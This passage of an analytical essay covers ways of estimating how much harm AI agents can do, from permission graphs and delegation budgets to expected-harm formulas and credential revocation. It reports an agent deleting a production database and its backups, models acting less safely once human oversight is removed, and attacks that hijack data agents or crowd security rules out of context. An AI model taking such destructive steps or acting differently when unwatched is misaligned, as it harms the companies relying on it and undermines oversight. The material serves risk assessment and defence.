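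The undecidability result does not apply to the reach search because the search works on a fixed list of nodes. The search can finish even with many AND nodes, since it can add at most one mark to each node. The list can stay fixed when accounts create new credentials, because one node can represent every token an account might create, provided that none of them can do more than the account itself. *Bounded Agents* (2026) builds this limit into each step of delegation. Where a new token could do more than its creator, the assessor has to draw the extra arrows in advance or state that the estimate does not cover them.

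### Chains of stolen identities

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) tested this kind of graph on a real organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, in a study of "identity snowball attacks". When someone logs in to a Windows network, their machine keeps a ticket that lets it act on their behalf. An attacker who takes over the machine can use the ticket to take over every other machine that person administers, collect the tickets there, and repeat the process.

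The researchers drew an arrow from each machine to the accounts that had logged in to it, from accounts to the groups they belonged to, and from accounts and groups to the machines they could administer. The graph, built from eight and a half days of data from March 2007, had 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million arrows. They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those that someone had logged in to. An attacker who controlled any one of 981 of these machines could have taken over more than 1,000 others.

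Their system, Heat-ray, looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. It favours arrows that lie on many of the shortest paths between machines. An administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the program uses the answers to estimate which other changes would stop people doing their jobs. After ten rounds, only 41 of 1,000 sampled machines could still start an attack that reached more than 1,000 others. This took under three hours and 1,745 accepted suggestions. The reduction assumes the organisation would make all of these changes. The researchers judged them practical using guidelines they had developed after working with its administrators.

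The comparison with simpler rules is the most relevant part for reviewing agents' permissions. Removing administrator rights from groups with many members and many machines left 503 of the 1,000 machines still able to start a large attack. Allowing powerful accounts to log in to only one machine left 776, and using both rules left 240. These rules are based on the size of each group or account, but the danger of an arrow depends on what leads to it and what lies beyond it. Reviewing an agent's permissions one by one has the same weakness.

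Heat-ray ignores when people logged in and assumes that anyone who has used a machine will use it again, so an attacker who waits will eventually get that person's ticket. This overstates how far an attacker could get in a given week. To check how much this mattered, Dunagan and colleagues ran another test in which tickets disappeared immediately after login and no login was repeated. In the median case, an attacker could still take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

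### Damage to dependent services

In the Heat-ray graph, an attacker who reaches a machine controls it. Dependency arrows are less certain, because a service may keep working when something it relies on fails. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, try to measure the damage that spreads along them. Their system, GuardedAct, checks the repairs that a language model proposes when part of a large web application fails. It gives each repair a score:

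B(a) = Σₛ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers the services within three links of the one being repaired. The weight w(s) is the amount of traffic that service s handles, scaled to between 0 and 1, and p(s | a) is the probability that the repair will degrade s. If a restart could degrade two services, one with weight 0.8 and probability 0.5 and the other with weight 0.3 and probability 0.2, the score is 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46.

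GuardedAct gets p by trying the repair in a simulated copy of the application. p is the share of the simulated period during which a service is much slower or produces many more errors than before. It is not quite a probability, because a service that is certain to fail for a quarter of the period gets the same value, 0.25, as one with a one-in-four chance of failing throughout.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network application with five kinds of fault, each repeated 100 times. When the model's repairs ran immediately, they degraded 25.6% of the services that had been working, and the application recovered in 64% of trials. With GuardedAct, the repairs degraded 5.2% of those services, and the application recovered in 87.4% of trials.

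The blast-radius score does not explain all of the improvement. Limiting the model to five types of repair, with no simulation, reduced the damage to 14.2%, and that reduction was more than half of the total improvement. GuardedAct also passed 35% of repairs to a person, while the comparison methods passed on none, so human involvement may have contributed too.

There is also a gap in the rule that decides which repairs need a person. GuardedAct calculates a confidence score:

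confidence = 1 − (B / Bₘₐₓ) × (1 − r)

Bₘₐₓ is the highest blast-radius score among the repairs being considered, and r is how easily someone can reverse a given type of repair. A repair runs automatically if its confidence is at least 0.6. Since B is never greater than Bₘₐₓ, the confidence is never lower than r. For restoring an earlier configuration, r is 0.9, so that repair always runs automatically, however many services it disrupts in the simulation.

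GuardedAct also relies on a complete list of which services depend on which. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a company whose services change quickly may not have one.

### Distance in a resource tree

Parisel measures something different, which is how far apart in an organisation two actions are. The organisation's resources form a tree, with the whole company at the top, divisions and departments below it, and individual resources at the bottom. The distance between actions a and b is:

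d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the top as 0, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that increases with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. With an F of 1.75, an action in Finance and one in Engineering are 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22 apart. The smallest unit that contains both a resource in Operations and one in Corporate is the whole company, at depth 0, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 ≈ 0.88.

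Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so reading a customer table counts the same as deleting it, even though the consequences are very different. Parisel states that the measure is "not an operation-severity metric", and he accounts for the type of operation elsewhere in the theory. But he calls the measure a "compositional blast radius", and a reader who takes the name literally could conclude that changing an agent's access from reading to deleting adds no danger. Confusing staging with production, as the PocketOS agent did, would probably also count as a short distance, because the two often belong to the same project.

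The measure is better suited to finding agents that connect distant parts of a company. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can exchange messages with the second or write something it reads, and if some pair of their actions is far enough apart. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything that it, or any agent it can reach by following the arrows, can do. This is the same reach search, with agents as the nodes.

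Requiring the actions to be far apart shortens the list of arrows, but it also removes real connections. In Parisel's example, one agent requests releases and another decides on them, and each reads something the other writes. There is an arrow from the requester to the decider but none back, because what the decider writes and what the requester reads are too close together in the tree. An attacker who controlled the decider could still mislead the requester. A company that wants an upper limit on reach should set the minimum distance to zero, and use higher values only to decide which connections to examine first.

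### What the graph gets wrong

An arrow means only that nothing would prevent a step, so a graph overstates how far an agent is likely to get. The agent in the worked example would have to open the right configuration file, recognise the token and have some reason to use it. The graph may also include expired credentials. These errors are acceptable in an upper limit, but a team that must check hundreds of harmless arrows may miss the dangerous one.

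Omissions are worse, because they make an agent look safer than it is. The search follows only the arrows someone has drawn, so it can miss unintended connections created by software flaws or by people. At Meta, for example, an engineer acted on an agent's advice and exposed data that the agent had no permission to access. Harrison and colleagues suggest leaving trusted people out of the table before asking whether a right can spread, since the answer would otherwise always be yes because a file's owner can give the right away. That makes the analysis more informative, but it assumes that nobody on the trusted list will do what a mistaken or compromised agent suggests.

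The most common omission may be a credential nobody knew about. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports a 2026 survey by 1Password, which sells tools for managing passwords and other secrets. The survey covered 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. About a quarter of developers said they write credentials directly into scripts or configuration files, and 40% give agents access that continues after the task ends. Agents reached unapproved data at about four in ten organisations, and across the survey they touched roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved.

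1Password has a commercial interest in these results because it is building a product that ties each credential to one agent and the person who authorised it. The figures also come from employees' reports rather than measurements of what agents did. The claim about twice as much data is particularly hard to interpret, because respondents would need good records to know how much data an agent had touched. One network administrator in the survey described the audit trails for non-human accounts as "basically nonexistent". The answers about developers' own habits are more credible, because people know whether they put passwords in scripts and have little reason to exaggerate.

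A company can look for missing arrows by scanning its files for secrets and comparing the graph with its access logs. If an agent has used a system that the graph does not connect it to, at least one arrow is missing. The graph may be incomplete even if the logs show no such access, because there may be a credential the agent has not come across yet.

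## From a list of reachable things to an amount of harm

A search of the permission graph produces a list of reachable things, which had six items for the bug-report agent. Counting the items would give the ticket system the same weight as the database of 200,000 customer records. An assessor can get closer to an amount of harm by scoring each item, estimating an average loss, or attacking a test copy of the agent and measuring the damage.

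### A score for each resource

*Bounded Agents* describes a gateway that sits between agents and their tools and checks every action before it runs. For one of these checks, the company gives each resource r a score:

blast(r) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

All three inputs run from 0 to 1. Scope reflects how many people and systems the damage would affect. Irreversibility is how far the damage would resist repair within the company's target time for recovery, and sensitivity comes from the company's own classification of its data. A company can replace the default weights with others that add up to 1. The paper works through five examples with illustrative inputs:

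| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Sending an external email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

The arithmetic is correct. The customer record, for instance, gets 0.24 + 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.72. The order is harder to defend.

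The production database probably belongs at the top, but its sensitivity is lower than a customer record's, which makes sense only if the database contains no customer records. If it contains any, its sensitivity should be 1.0 and its score 0.92.

Ranking an external email above a customer record is more doubtful. About half of the email's score comes from its irreversibility, which also made a lunch invitation score as high as a deleted database in Shi and colleagues' formula. Exposing a customer's record is worse than sending most emails. The production database also has a single score, whether an agent reads it or deletes it. *Bounded Agents* scores individual actions separately to determine when a person must approve one, but it uses the resource scores for each agent's budget.

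The email's lead also depends on the weights. Doubling the weight on sensitivity makes all three weights equal, and the customer record then scores 0.77 and the email 0.73. The paper requires that a resource with higher inputs on all three factors not get a lower score. This requirement doesn't determine the order of any two of the email, the record and the database, because each has a higher input than each of the others on at least one factor.

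*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memories of agents, checks its comparison of attacks by recalculating it 1,000 times, each time multiplying the weights by factors between 0.5 and 2. In the table above, changes of that size never put the customer record above the database, and they put the email above it only near the extreme case, where the weight on irreversibility doubles and the other two halve. The database's position is therefore fairly secure, but the order of the email and the record is close to arbitrary.

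A company could instead ask experts to rank the resources, then choose weights that reproduce their ranking. *Bounded Agents* suggests this for its score of individual actions, and accepts weights if Kendall's τ is at least 0.8. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five resources make ten pairs, so if the experts disagreed with the table only about the order of the email and the record, τ would be (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and the weights would pass.

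Adding the factors together can also overrate a harmless action. Suppose an agent permanently deletes a scratch file that nobody uses. With a scope of 0, an irreversibility of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, the file scores 0.40, the same as a confidential document shared by a whole team. Multiplying the factors would give the scratch file a score of 0, and would also put the customer record (0.42) above the email (0.35). But it would also give 0 to a fully reversible outage that stops a hospital's computers for an hour. Before using either formula, a company should try it on a few cases where it already knows the answer.

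### When agents delegate to other agents

*Bounded Agents* uses the scores to limit what an agent can affect when it receives work from another agent. Number the members of a chain of delegation, starting with the person at 0. Let R(i) be the resources that member i may use, c(i) the ceiling on the total score of the resources it uses, and u(i) the amount of that budget already spent. The maximal blast radius of member i is:

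BR(i) = { r in R(i) : blast(r) ≤ c(i) − u(i) }

In words, it is every permitted resource whose score fits within the remaining budget. *Bounded Agents* proves that this set cannot grow as work passes down the chain:

1. The gateway gives each new agent only those of its delegator's resources that the new agent's role also allows. So R(i) is contained in R(i − 1).
2. The ceiling can only stay the same or fall, and the new agent inherits everything its delegator has spent. So c(i) − u(i) is no larger than c(i − 1) − u(i − 1).
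3. A resource that fits within the smaller remaining budget also fits within the larger one. So BR(i) is contained in BR(i − 1), and the same argument applies to each later step.

The proof is valid, but it allows the set to stay the same size at every step. The paper claims that the bound is strictly decreasing because the ceiling falls by 30% at each step by default, but only the ceiling has to shrink. If the person starts with a ceiling of 1, the first three agents have ceilings of 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343. The first two agents can use the same two of the table's five resources, the shared document and the calendar entry, and only the third agent has a smaller set.

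The budget is also a poor way to separate large harms from small ones. Two customer records count for 1.44 against it, and the production database counts for 0.88. Any ceiling that lets a support agent open two customer records in one session is therefore high enough to let it use the whole database. The company has to keep the database out of the agent's permitted resources, or rely on one of the gateway's other checks, such as its limit on irreversible effects.

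The theorem assumes that the gateway narrows the permissions itself, gives each resource the same score for every agent, and carries spending down the chain. If an agent delegates work and then uses up most of its budget, the sub-agent may be able to use resources that its delegator cannot, unless the gateway also charges this spending to the sub-agent.

The proof also covers only one chain at a time. An agent with a ceiling of 1 might create three sub-agents, each with a ceiling of 0.7. Each could edit a different shared document, and if each edit counts 0.40 toward the ceiling, the total is 1.2. None of the sub-agents could use a resource that was closed to the first agent, but together they could exceed its ceiling unless they share one account.

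Finally, every action must go through the gateway. The gateway, like Railway's MCP server, cannot stop an agent that uses a stray token to send requests from a terminal. The theorem limits the authority that a company passes from one agent to another, so an assessor who uses it as a limit on reach also has to show that the agent cannot act outside the gateway.

### Expected harm

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying three numbers: the probability that the borrower defaults, the fraction of the debt the bank would fail to recover, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Their formula is:

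expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

If each step the agent takes has a probability h of being harmful, and the agent takes T steps before anyone reviews its work, then:

probability of harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Severity is the size of the harm, reduced by the chance of putting it right:

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

Here ψ is the probability of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the probability of remedying it once detected. Blast radius is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within the action's scope.

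Suppose h is 0.001 and the agent takes 100 steps. The probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Suppose also that a harmful action would cost $50 for each of 200,000 records, that the company has an 80% chance of detecting it in time, and that it could then remedy half of such cases. So ψ is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and severity is $30 a record. The expected harm is:

0.095 × $30 × 200,000 ≈ $570,000

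This calculation assumes that every harmful action affects all 200,000 records. Most mistakes would probably affect far fewer. If one harmful action in a hundred affected the whole database and the others affected one record each, the mean would be about 2,001 records and the expected harm about $5,700. Multiplying a probability by the total number of reachable records therefore gives neither the average loss nor the worst case. To give the average loss, the third factor should be the mean number of records affected per harmful action, which cannot be determined from a permission graph.

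### Does risk grow faster than autonomy?

If the agent takes 200 steps instead of 100, Nagaraj and Lee's formula puts the probability of at least one harmful action at 18.1% instead of 9.5%, which is slightly less than double. Each step adds a little less than the one before, because it can cause the first harmful action only if all the earlier steps were harmless. This contradicts Nagaraj and Lee's claim that doubling the number of steps raises the probability "super-linearly" when h is small.

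The expected number of harmful actions does double, from 0.1 to 0.2. This is often the better quantity for a long-running agent. If h is 0.01 and the agent takes 500 steps, the probability of at least one harmful action is 99.3%, but the expected number is 5. If each harmful action does separate damage, multiplying the damage per action by the probability understates the expected loss by a factor of about five.

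The probability can grow faster than the number of steps if h rises during a session. With an h of 0.001 for the first 100 steps and 0.002 for the next 100, it reaches 25.9%, which is 2.7 times the figure for 100 steps. There is some evidence that long sessions can raise h. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answer questions by querying databases and running code. In one attack, a series of ordinary requests produced enough results to crowd the security rules out of the model's attention, and the attacker then asked for something the rules prohibited. The success rate ranged from 0% to 64% across four open-source agents. The attacker deliberately lengthened these sessions, so the figures do not show how quickly h rises in ordinary work.

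Estimating h is difficult even if it is constant. An agent with an h of 0.001 has about a 5% chance of taking 3,000 steps without a harmful one, so a log of 3,000 harmless steps rules out only values of h above 0.001, at the usual 95% confidence level. An h of 0.001 would still mean a 9.5% chance of harm in the next 100 steps. The inference also assumes that those steps will resemble the logged ones, which they won't if the company gives the agent a new task or an attacker targets it.

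### When everything gets worse at once

Estimating the average of each factor separately and multiplying the averages works only if the factors are unrelated. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, and may also switch off the logs that would reveal them and obtain more access, so all three factors can rise together.

For example, suppose that in 90% of sessions there is a 5% chance of a harmful action, the company fails to remedy 20% of the harm, and 1,000 records are within reach. In the other 10%, an attacker raises these figures to 50%, 80% and 10,000. The expected number of records harmed is:

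0.9 × (0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 10,000) = 9 + 400 = 409

The three factors average 9.5%, 26% and 1,900 records, and the product of these averages is 47 records. If the company used this product as its estimate, it would underestimate its expected harm almost ninefold, even though each average is correct.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, with an attack in 3% of them. The average financial loss was $1,775 a session, 2.12 times the $838 obtained by multiplying the averages. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% involved an attack. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs to illustrate the effect, so the ratio is not an estimate for real companies. It depends on how often attacks happen and how large their effects are, as the larger ratio in the example above shows.

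Mistakes can have the same effect without an attacker. At PocketOS, the call that deleted the database also erased the backups kept in the same volume, so one event both increased the damage and removed the customer's usual way of repairing it. An assessor can avoid the problem by calculating the expected harm separately for a few situations, such as ordinary work, an attack and an unattended overnight run, and averaging the results, weighted by how common each situation is.

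### Harms that share no unit

Expected harm can be a single number only if all the harms are measured in the same unit. An agent might lose money, expose personal data and break a regulation in one session. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is "no defensible exchange rate" between these harms, and that choosing a rate hides a value judgement in a constant.

Suppose agent A is expected to cause $10,000 in losses and expose 10 records a year, while agent B is expected to cause $2,000 in losses and expose 500 records. If the company values an exposed record at $10, A's total is $10,100 and B's is $7,000, so A looks worse. At $100 a record, the totals are $11,000 and $52,000, and B looks much worse. The ranking changes at about $16 a record. A manager who saw only the totals wouldn't know that the ranking depended on the value assigned to a record.

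I think the company can't avoid putting a price on an exposed record when it chooses which agent to fix, but the report that informs the choice doesn't need to include one. If the company can afford to fix only one agent and fixes A, it has acted as if an exposed record were worth less than $16, even if it never named a price.

Someone who sees the dollars and the records separately can work out the price per record at which the ranking changes. They may be fairly sure that their own price is above or below that threshold, even if they can't state their price exactly.

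Nagaraj and Lee set a separate limit for each kind of harm and look for combinations of safeguards that meet all the limits. A company can then treat some harms as unacceptable at any price, but it still has to choose the limits, and a limit of 100 exposed records is as much a value judgement as a price of $16.

### Measuring damage in a test

Scores and formulas rely on estimated inputs, but a test can measure some of them directly. Researchers build an imitation of a company's systems, attack the agent, and compare the systems before and afterwards. Many such tests report only the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. This rate counts drafting a misleading email the same as deleting a code repository.

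*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* presents DamageFlow, a set of tests that measures how much damage an attack does as well as whether it succeeds. The damage score combines the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far the effect spreads and the effort needed to recover. A program calculates the score from changes to simulated email, document and code systems, so an agent's explanation of its intentions doesn't affect it. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attackers succeeded 20% of the time against each of two agents, but one agent's damage score was 89 times the other's.

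The pilot is good evidence that agents with equal success rates can do very different amounts of damage, but weaker evidence of how large the difference usually is. If both agents faced all 80 scenarios, each failed in only 16, so a single scenario can account for the 89-fold difference in their scores. For example, one agent could have 16 failures of 1 point each, while the other has 15 failures of 1 point and one of 1,409 points. The ratio also depends on how many points the designers assign to a deleted repository compared with a misleading email, so it does not mean that one agent would cost a company 89 times as much.

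Some damage can be measured in money. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes tests that start each run from fresh data and compare the database before and after. For five tasks, the database contains prices or costs, so the tests can report the damage in dollars. The other tasks get only a severity class, because no database column gives the cost of an error such as wrongly reassigning a support case.

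Another approach is to grade the worst thing the agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) uses seven levels, from L0, where the agent does only what its user asked, to L6, where it combines actions into an escalating chain, such as emailing data to an outsider and then deleting the record of the email. One defence in its tests had an attack success rate of zero, but the agent still took an action outside its permitted area, which this grading catches. The grade doesn't measure quantity, however, so an agent that leaks one file gets the same grade as one that leaks a hundred.

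### How far hijacked agents got

Wang and colleagues measured how far the effects of an attack spread. They used five levels:

- Level 0: the attack has no effect.
- Level 1: the effect is confined to one response.
- Level 2: the effect persists through the session, for example because the agent has changed its plan.
- Level 3: the effect reaches the container or sandbox in which the agent runs.
- Level 4: the effect reaches the host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace.

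They ran 150 attempts to hijack each of four open-source agents. The results for DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA were similar enough to show as a range:

| Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 76.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 0% | 9.3% |
| DB-GPT | 59.3% | 10.7% | 18.7% | 11.3% | 0% |
| DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA | 63.3–76.7% | 3.3–12.7% | 17.3–19.3% | 0% | 2.7–4.7% |

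Of the attacks on DB-GPT, 41% had some effect, compared with 24% for DataInterpreter. But no attack on DB-GPT reached the host computer, while 14 attacks on DataInterpreter did. DB-GPT runs generated code in a sandbox, which stopped 17 attacks at level 3. Fewer attacks on DataInterpreter succeeded because it often failed to connect to the database, not because it was better defended. If that fault were repaired, more attacks might succeed and more might reach the host.

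The average level is 0.60 for DataInterpreter and 0.82 for DB-GPT, which again makes DB-GPT look worse. But averaging treats the steps from level 1 to level 2 and from level 3 to level 4 as equally serious. In some of the level 4 cases, the attack created scheduled tasks on the host that would keep running the attacker's commands. A company that fears this more than a corrupted session should compare the level 4 figures instead of the averages.

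Spread is also different from harm. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an attacker asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except the North, which has only one taxpayer. The difference is that person's tax bill. Nothing has changed in the session or on the computer, so this leak of a private record would be a level 1 effect, while a pointless empty file in the sandbox would be at level 3.

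Wang and colleagues apply these levels only to hijacking. For attacks that plant false information, they measure how close the agent's answer comes to the attacker's intended figure. For attacks that waste resources, they divide the resources the attack uses by those a normal request uses. They keep the measures separate because success means something different for each kind of attack.

Even a single measure can produce conflicting rankings at different thresholds. In one attack, a request leads the agent to run an extremely resource-intensive database query. The attack made DeepAnalyze use at least five times the normal resources in 60% of cases, compared with 36% for LAMBDA. At twenty times the normal resources, the order reverses, with 20% for DeepAnalyze and 32% for LAMBDA. Which agent is riskier depends on how much waste the company can tolerate.

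### What each measure leaves out

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, list six features of a situation that make an action more or less dangerous:

- Harm intensity: how harmful the direct result is, such as a scheduling error compared with leaked passwords.
- Scale: how many people or things the action directly touches.
- Target susceptibility: how sensitive or defenceless they are.
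- System dependency: how much other people and systems rely on the affected component.
- Oversight: whether anyone can review or stop the action before it takes effect.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can restore the affected thing afterwards.

The list was designed to test how models respond to risk, but it also works as a checklist for the measures above. The table gives the closest match for each feature.

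| Feature | *Bounded Agents* | Nagaraj and Lee | DamageFlow | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | None | Magnitude | Action impact | None |
| Scale | Scope | Blast radius | No separate term | None |
| Target susceptibility | Sensitivity | No separate term | Resource sensitivity | None |
| System dependency | Partly scope | No separate term | Partly spread | Partly level |
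| Oversight | None | Partly detection | None | None |
| Reversibility | Irreversibility | Chance of remedy | Recovery cost | None |

A gap in the table is not always a fault. Wang and colleagues intended their levels to measure spread, and they do. *Bounded Agents* covers oversight in a separate approval rule. A gap matters when someone uses a measure to judge something it leaves out, such as treating a low spread level as proof that an attack did little harm.

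System dependency is treated least precisely. *HARP* (2026), a framework for groups of agents, measures something similar by comparing the total disruption across all agents with the disruption in the agents under attack. An assessor using another measure can count the services that depend on the damaged one, if the permission graph includes arrows for those dependencies.

Oversight is the most worrying gap, because it can change what an agent does as well as whether anyone catches it. Shang and colleagues took 157 recorded sessions in which an agent faced a risk that no attacker had created. They stopped each session at a critical decision, changed one feature of the situation and asked a model for the next action. Among 86 cases where the original action was safe, removing oversight made 45 unsafe (52.3%). Changing the scale made 14 of 78 such cases unsafe (17.9%). Models sometimes choose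 differently when given the same situation twice, but that would affect both figures, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

Some of the 45 cases may involve the same action in both versions. For example, a request to delete a file is safe if it triggers a confirmation prompt and unsafe if it runs immediately. In other cases, the models' behaviour changed. Models that had not sent customers' personal data outside the company did so once the user had approved sharing in advance and become unavailable, even though the data was no less sensitive.

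The experiment covers only the next action in each session, and a panel of language models judged which actions were safe. On 84 test items, a similar panel agreed with human judges 78.6% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the direction matters for the expected-harm formula because removing a human reviewer can raise h as well as lower the chance of detecting a harmful action. A company that measures h while its staff are approving the agent's actions will probably underestimate it for nights and weekends when nobody is there to approve them.

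## What replacing a credential restores

Nagaraj and Lee's formula for expected harm includes the chance that a company can remedy damage after noticing it. When a credential leaks, most companies try replacing it first. This can end an intruder's access, sometimes only after a delay, but it has no effect on data the intruder has already deleted or copied.

### Why replacement works

A token gives access to a service only because the issuer that created it and the verifier that checks it on each request both treat it as valid. If they stop accepting it, every copy becomes useless, including copies the owner doesn't know about, so the owner doesn't have to find the thief. This doesn't work for a stolen customer list, because the thief can read it without anyone accepting it.

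A token also stops working at the expiry time its issuer set. Until then, creating a new token without revoking the old one leaves the old one usable by anyone who has it.

Deleting a leaked token from a file does not disable it. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, hid nine credentials in a simulated code repository and had an AI agent examine it. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them*, an article written in GitGuardian's voice, the agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated, including a key that had been removed in the next version of the code. Repositories keep their earlier versions, so a deleted key stays readable, and it works until someone revokes it.

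### Tokens that outlive their revocation

How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the verifier checks tokens. OAuth is widely used to let one application act on a user's account at another service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to cancel OAuth tokens and describes two token designs. In one, the token refers to a record kept by the issuer, and the verifier checks with the issuer on every request. Once the issuer cancels the record, the next request fails.

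In the other design, the token is self-contained. It includes its permissions and expiry time, and the verifier can check it without contacting the issuer. Typically the issuer signs the token with a private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. HashiCorp's setup guide *Configure Microsoft Entra ID for agentic IAM*, for example, lists a web address for downloading these public keys. Checking tokens this way saves a request to the issuer each time, but a verifier that never contacts the issuer will accept a revoked token until it expires, even if the company has ended its owner's access.

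Many services limit the problem by issuing tokens in pairs. An access token lets the agent use the service and might last an hour. A refresh token lasts longer but can only be used to get new access tokens from the issuer. Revoking the refresh token prevents the agent from getting another access token, but the one it already has may work until it expires. The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. An issuer could tell verifiers about each revocation directly, but Lodderstedt and colleagues had no standard method for doing so.

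Even where an issuer can revoke access tokens, the revocation may take effect on some of its servers later than on others. The issuer also returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for a string it doesn't recognise, which is reasonable because an unrecognised string gives no access. But an employee who pastes the wrong token during an emergency will get a success code while the stolen token still works. It is safer to try the stolen token afterwards and check that it fails.

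A standard revocation request names one token, which is inconvenient if an agent has used its owner's account to obtain dozens. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft with an expiry date of 29 August 2026, proposes a single request that would cancel all of a user's tokens and force a new login.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the first harmful action until the agent or attacker can no longer act. For a credential, it has four parts:

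exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time to revoke + remaining life of issued tokens

Suppose an agent performs five actions a second. Its company needs 8 minutes to notice a problem, 3 to decide to cut the agent off and 1 to revoke its refresh token. In those 12 minutes the agent performs 12 × 60 × 5 = 3,600 actions. If its current access token lasts another 60 minutes, it can perform 18,000 more after the revocation, which is five-sixths of the total of 21,600.

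Halving the company's 12-minute response time would prevent 1,800 actions, while issuing access tokens that last 5 minutes would prevent 16,500. The drawback of short-lived tokens is that if the issuer fails, the agent and everything else that uses them will stop within five minutes.

Sixty minutes is the worst case for an hour-long token. If an agent requests a new token only when the old one expires, the current token has half an hour left on average, and the total falls to 12,600 actions. An attacker can request a new access token every minute, so that the latest one always has almost an hour left. The company can also stop the program that runs a faulty agent, and then the remaining life of the agent's tokens matters only if someone else has a copy.

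A formula from telecommunications turns the window directly into damage. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, consider an agent that keeps using another company's faulty tool because nobody has told it about the fault. If the fault first affects a set of size |B₀|, and the agent uses the tool r times a second, then after t seconds the affected set has size:

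|B(t)| = |B₀| × (1 + r × t)

At five uses a second, the affected set grows to 21,601 times its original size in 72 minutes. Sharma and colleagues call this linear estimate a lower bound, because damage may spread faster in a highly connected network. But the estimate can also be far too high. The formula assumes that each use affects as many new things as the first did, whereas an agent that keeps changing the same ten radio masts affects only those ten. The affected set also can't exceed the agent's reach, so its growth has to level off eventually.

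Their conclusion that notification in under a second would keep the damage close to |B₀| holds only if the agent rarely uses the tool. At five uses a second, a half-second delay increases the damage to 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 times |B₀|.

### When the first call does the damage

The length of the window matters only if later actions add to the damage. If each action sends a wrong invoice that costs $1 to correct, closing the window after 12 minutes instead of 72 reduces the loss from $21,600 to $3,600. If the first action deletes the only copy of a database worth $500,000, the loss is $500,000 however long the window lasts. The PocketOS deletion was close to this case because a single call removed the database and its backups.

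Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intruder who controlled two identities belonging to a company's software on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In the main destructive sequence, which took about seven minutes, the intruder made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts and deleted most of the accounts targeted. A company that needed 12 minutes to revoke a compromised identity would have done so about five minutes after the sequence finished. Resource locks and deletion protection stopped some of the attempts without anyone having to notice the attack.

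The intruder had also spent about 15.5 hours exploring the company's systems with the other identity. If most of this came before the deletions, as seems likely, the company had hours to act. It would have had to revoke both identities, because the one doing most of the exploring was not the one that deleted the accounts. The exposure window leaves out the time before the deletions because it starts with the first harmful action, so a company that tracks only the window will undervalue an alarm that goes off during the exploration.

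### The theft at Salesloft Drift

Drift is Salesloft's AI chatbot, which businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It had tokens for those businesses' accounts at other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to SecurityWeek, and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems without having to deceive the chatbot.

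Google's account of the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Larsen said Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 organisations that had confirmed an impact. The true number probably lies between the two, because the larger figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing, and some that lost data may not have announced it.

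One of the victims, Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
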